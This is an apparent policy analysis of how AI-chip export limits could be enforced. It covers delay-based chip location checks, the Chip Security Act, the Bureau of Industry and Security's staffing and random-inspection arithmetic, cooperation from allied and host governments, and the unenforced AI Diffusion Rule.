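Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over ordinary optical fiber. Signals in radio links or hollow fiber travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum, but the chip would still need about 17 milliseconds.

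| Round-trip time | Maximum distance, ordinary fiber | Maximum distance, light in a vacuum | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | The chip is not in China |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | The chip could be in Singapore or Shenzhen |

A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves almost nothing about its location, because internet traffic may take a roundabout route, the network may be busy, and the chip needs time to sign. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining several landmarks and using past measurements to find the most likely location. This estimate is more precise but not guaranteed, because it assumes normal internet speeds and can be wrong when someone uses an unusually fast private line.

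An operator can always delay a reply to hide where a chip is. A rule would therefore have to require a fast reply from the registered location and treat repeated slow replies as a reason to inspect. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could use a computer in Singapore to reply in its place, and a smuggler who took over a landmark could falsify the timing. The method also cannot locate a chip stored in a warehouse, because a chip must be running and connected to reply.

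### Accuracy and cost

The best-known accuracy figures come from ordinary computers. In 2007 researchers at Cornell University reported a median error of 22 miles for Octant, a system that locates internet computers mainly by delay, but nobody was trying to hide those computers' locations. Developers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald, but there seems to be no published figure for its accuracy or large trial against people trying to fool it.

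*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method relatively imprecise and estimates that it would take two to four years to develop, longer than Avellar and Grunewald expect. Low precision is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to enforce every country quota, since Johor and Singapore are only about a kilometer apart at the narrowest point of the strait. A chip moved across it would count against a different country's quota, but its response time would hardly change.

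Cost is not much of an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 310 GPUs at $40,000 each.

### Security, privacy and Nvidia's software

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that compulsory location features could create new vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems that depend on them. This objection is serious, because attackers would have good reason to study any code that runs on millions of valuable processors. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports location checks, replies that pings protect privacy and don't allow government surveillance. A landmark does need only a signature and a time, not a customer's data. But a list of where every company keeps its chips would still be sensitive and would need protection.

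Buyers may distrust the feature even if it is safe. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls to track chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, but Huawei can still use the suspicion to sell its own chips.

Nvidia is developing software, starting with its Blackwell chips, that estimates a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The software could help an honest company find its own missing equipment, but customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would not.

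The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether compulsory tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster later described Nvidia's private response as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer requests for comment. Both statements could be true, because building the feature into Nvidia's next chips is easier than making it secure on every company's chips by a legal deadline.

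### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips within a year of becoming law. Besides location signals, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by American companies that keep secure control of their chips, and other methods that the Secretary approves. Rehman notes that the March 2026 version still leaves the choice to Commerce (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). A future Secretary could therefore satisfy the act mainly with site visits and paperwork.

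Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, since a company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Commerce could fix this by ordering audits at short notice, which the bill doesn't appear to forbid.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*. In July, its supporters expected to attach it and two other chip measures to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of December 5, the Chip Security Act is not law.

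### Money, staff and inspections

BIS's enforcement unit is small but growing. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) gives its funding for fiscal 2025, and *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) gives the later budgets. Axios (2025) gives the number of officers abroad in 2025.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
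| Enforcement positions | Not given | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

Representative Kamlager-Dove's office put the number of export control officers abroad at only 11 in February 2026. Kessler's figure of 25 dates from July and may include unfilled posts or other kinds of staff. Not all of the 299 positions are for agents. A former BIS agent told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that most field offices had about 10 to 12 agents.

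The House's fiscal 2027 spending bill provides $450 million for BIS as a whole, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, up from $235 million the year before. BIS will need to hire both quickly and well. GAO called for better workforce planning in June 2025, when license reviews were already slowing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, covering every kind of controlled product. All but 54 took place after delivery. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks, or roughly 135 each if there were 12 officers.

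Nobody seems to have counted the foreign data centers that hold controlled AI chips. Commercial directories list roughly 12,000 data centers worldwide, of which about 6,500 are outside the United States. If a fifth of those had controlled chips, visiting each one once a year would take 1,300 checks, or 71% of the number BIS carried out in fiscal 2025. If all of them did, it would take 6,500 checks, about three and a half times the fiscal 2025 total. Neither estimate includes the server rooms of universities and small companies.

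At 135 checks per officer, 65 officers could make about 8,800 visits a year. The requested staff would be enough if officers could keep up that rate, but checking thousands of GPUs takes longer than checking one machine tool.

BIS also has to act on what its officers find. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks in China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, a period with 9.3 million exports. Staff had left 99 of the checks open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. In 13 other cases, they had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors, partly because their computer system can't flag overdue checks.

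Officers inspect only about 0.007% of exports, but most exports don't need a visit, and a small number of checks can work well if officers choose the right ones. However, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, found weaknesses in how officers choose which exports to check.

### How many random checks are enough?

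Suppose a fraction *d* of the chips on a list has gone missing, and inspectors pick *n* chips from the list at random. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 5,000 of 500,000 chips abroad had gone to China, 299 checks would probably reveal it. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips, as long as that total is large, so BIS could easily check a worldwide sample of this kind.

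Inspectors have to sample individual chips rather than data centers, though. If all 5,000 came from one of 1,000 data centers, inspectors would have to visit 950 randomly chosen sites for the same 95% chance. Picking serial numbers at random leads them more often to the sites that claim the most chips.

The method would have suited the Megaspeed case. Nvidia at first couldn't find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. If those had really left, checking seven serial numbers chosen at random would have had a 96% chance of turning up at least one missing chip. An independent random check could also have quickly tested Nvidia's later statement that it had found nearly all of the chips.

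Country quotas greatly increase the number of checks needed. To detect a 1% loss separately in each of 150 countries, inspectors would need up to 44,850 checks, 24 times BIS's total for fiscal 2025. Countries with few chips would need fewer checks, but BIS would still have to choose between checking every country lightly and checking the riskiest ones thoroughly.

These numbers also assume that inspectors never make mistakes. If replicas fooled them half the time, they would need 598 checks instead of 299 to detect a 1% loss. Ordinary chip failures can also cause false alarms. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a sample of 299 would include one or two chips that technicians had thrown away, unless owners kept the registry up to date.

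### Why partner governments matter

US officials have no right to inspect a data center in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's consent. Local searches, arrests and customs seizures also depend on its consent. US law applies to a foreign reseller, but prosecutors may need another country to extradite the person who runs the business.

Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, which makes the company harder to supply. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving it to the Entity List. This pressure works best on companies that still want American goods, and it does not recover chips that are already gone.

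Allies with important chip industries have their own powers:

| Government | Main legal basis | What it can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Chips from TSMC and Taiwanese packaging plants; since June 2025, listed goods for Huawei and SMIC need permits |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act and a separate law on industrial technology | Memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, and the know-how to make it |
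| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Chipmaking equipment, including 23 types added in July 2023 |
| Netherlands | EU dual-use regulation and national orders | ASML's lithography machines, under national controls since September 2023 |
| Germany | EU dual-use regulation and the Foreign Trade and Payments Act | Optics and lasers that ASML needs |

These powers work best at the border. Taiwan can refuse a permit for a shipment to Malaysia but has little control over a later sale in Kuala Lumpur, whereas US law still applies when the chip is resold. Allies also could not simply adopt an American quota, because Germany could hardly limit how many chips Polish buyers purchase within the EU's single market.

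The allies also disagree with Washington about what to restrict. In its annual report, BIS complains of gaps between American and allied controls, especially on chipmaking equipment and components. It also mentions new trade agreements in which several countries promised to align their controls and cooperate on enforcement. These promises could help BIS more than a few extra inspectors would, if the partners have the staff to carry them out.

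### Permits in Malaysia, prosecutions in Singapore

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. Companies must notify the government at least 30 days in advance. The rule gives Malaysian officers grounds under Malaysian law to stop a shipment, as they have since done at Kuala Lumpur's airport. But it covers only chips that leave the country, so a Chinese company can rent GPUs in Johor without a permit.

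In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Prosecutors have to prove that the men lied, not that they broke American export rules, so Singapore can act without promising to enforce every US control. But fraud law requires a false statement, and there may not be one if a company buys servers honestly and sells them to China a year later.

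Both governments have taken political risks by acting, and the United States then put both countries on its list of five. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choices. Without that evidence, Indonesia's government, for example, wouldn't know what to fix to get off the list.

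### Acting alone or with allies

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled trade with the Soviet bloc through COCOM, a committee that operated from about 1950 to 1994 and had 17 members by the end. The members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, is much weaker. Its 42 members agree on common lists and exchange information, but each decides on its own exports.

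| | US licensing alone | COCOM | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a sensitive sale | Washington | All members, for exceptions | The exporting country |
| Speed of changing the rules | Days to months | Slow | Slow, since any member can object |
| Inspection abroad | By consent or under pressure | Mostly each member's own job | Each member's own job |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is poorly suited to AI chip quotas because Russia, as a member, can block changes to its control lists, and Taiwan is not a member.

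A small group like COCOM would fit the industry better. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany control nearly every important step outside China. A joint license would be harder to evade by changing suppliers, and no single president could abolish it alone. But companies could evade COCOM's controls too. In 1987 the public learned that Japan's Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, using false paperwork to get them past Japanese officials.

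COCOM's members were also restricting a common enemy, whereas a worldwide quota would restrict friendly countries too. Partners would want a say in setting it. South Korea might ask why Indonesia, an important customer, should get no more than Luxembourg. Washington would have to give up some control in return for help with enforcement. So far it has mostly avoided that trade by relying on the foreign direct product rule.

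### A rule in force that nobody enforced

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most companies had to comply with it. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The announcement was also unclear, because Commerce wrote in the web version that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

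Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting them. Commerce argued that the announcement was only a first step and a description of how it would use its discretion. In May 2026 GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the promise not to enforce was final. The promise applied to everyone, took effect immediately and changed what companies had to do in practice, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

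GAO's decision did not make BIS enforce the quotas, and formal rescission in November ended most of the dispute. But a distributor that shipped 2,000 H100s to Poland in August 2025, for example, would have needed a license under the regulations, even though officials had said they would not enforce that requirement. A court would probably not punish the distributor for relying on those statements and shipping without a license, but its lawyers couldn't rule out an investigation by a later administration, since the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties.

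Uncertainty about whether a rule will survive also makes companies less willing to spend money on compliance. Suppose a system for tracking customers costs $6 million and would save $15 million in delays and penalties if the rule survives. It is worth buying only if the company thinks the chance of survival is above 40%. Companies that prepared for the AI Diffusion Rule lost money that their competitors saved by waiting, so both have a reason to wait next time.

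The same applies to governments that must hire inspectors or pass a law to support an American rule. Smugglers also benefit, because prosecutors must prove that a defendant knowingly broke the law, which is harder when honest lawyers disagree about what the law requires. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes high staff turnover at BIS and less contact with the public over the same period, so companies also had fewer chances to ask BIS what the rules meant.

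### Which conditions have the best evidence?

The conditions below run from the best supported to the least. The order reflects the evidence and not how much each condition matters.

| Condition for enforcing the limits | Evidence for it | What weakens the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies control production | Strong: Chinese chipmakers are still short of foreign memory and tools | Says little about chips after delivery |
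| Officials make checks and follow them up | Strong: auditors found missed checks and ignored results | Nobody has measured how much smuggling better follow-up would prevent |
| Host governments cooperate | Fairly strong: seizures in Malaysia, charges in Singapore | A few cases, with no comparison group |
| Officials know which chips should be where | Moderate: the dispute over Megaspeed's count | BIS has never run a worldwide registry |
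| The rules stay in place | Moderate: the legal confusion is well documented | Its effect on compliance is mostly inference |
| Chips prove their own location | Weak in practice, although the physics is sound | No large public test against smugglers |

Location verification ranks last mainly because nobody has tried it at scale, but BIS could run a trial within a year. It could register 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in Malaysia and Thailand, pay a team to fake the locations of some, and publish how many of the fakes it detected.
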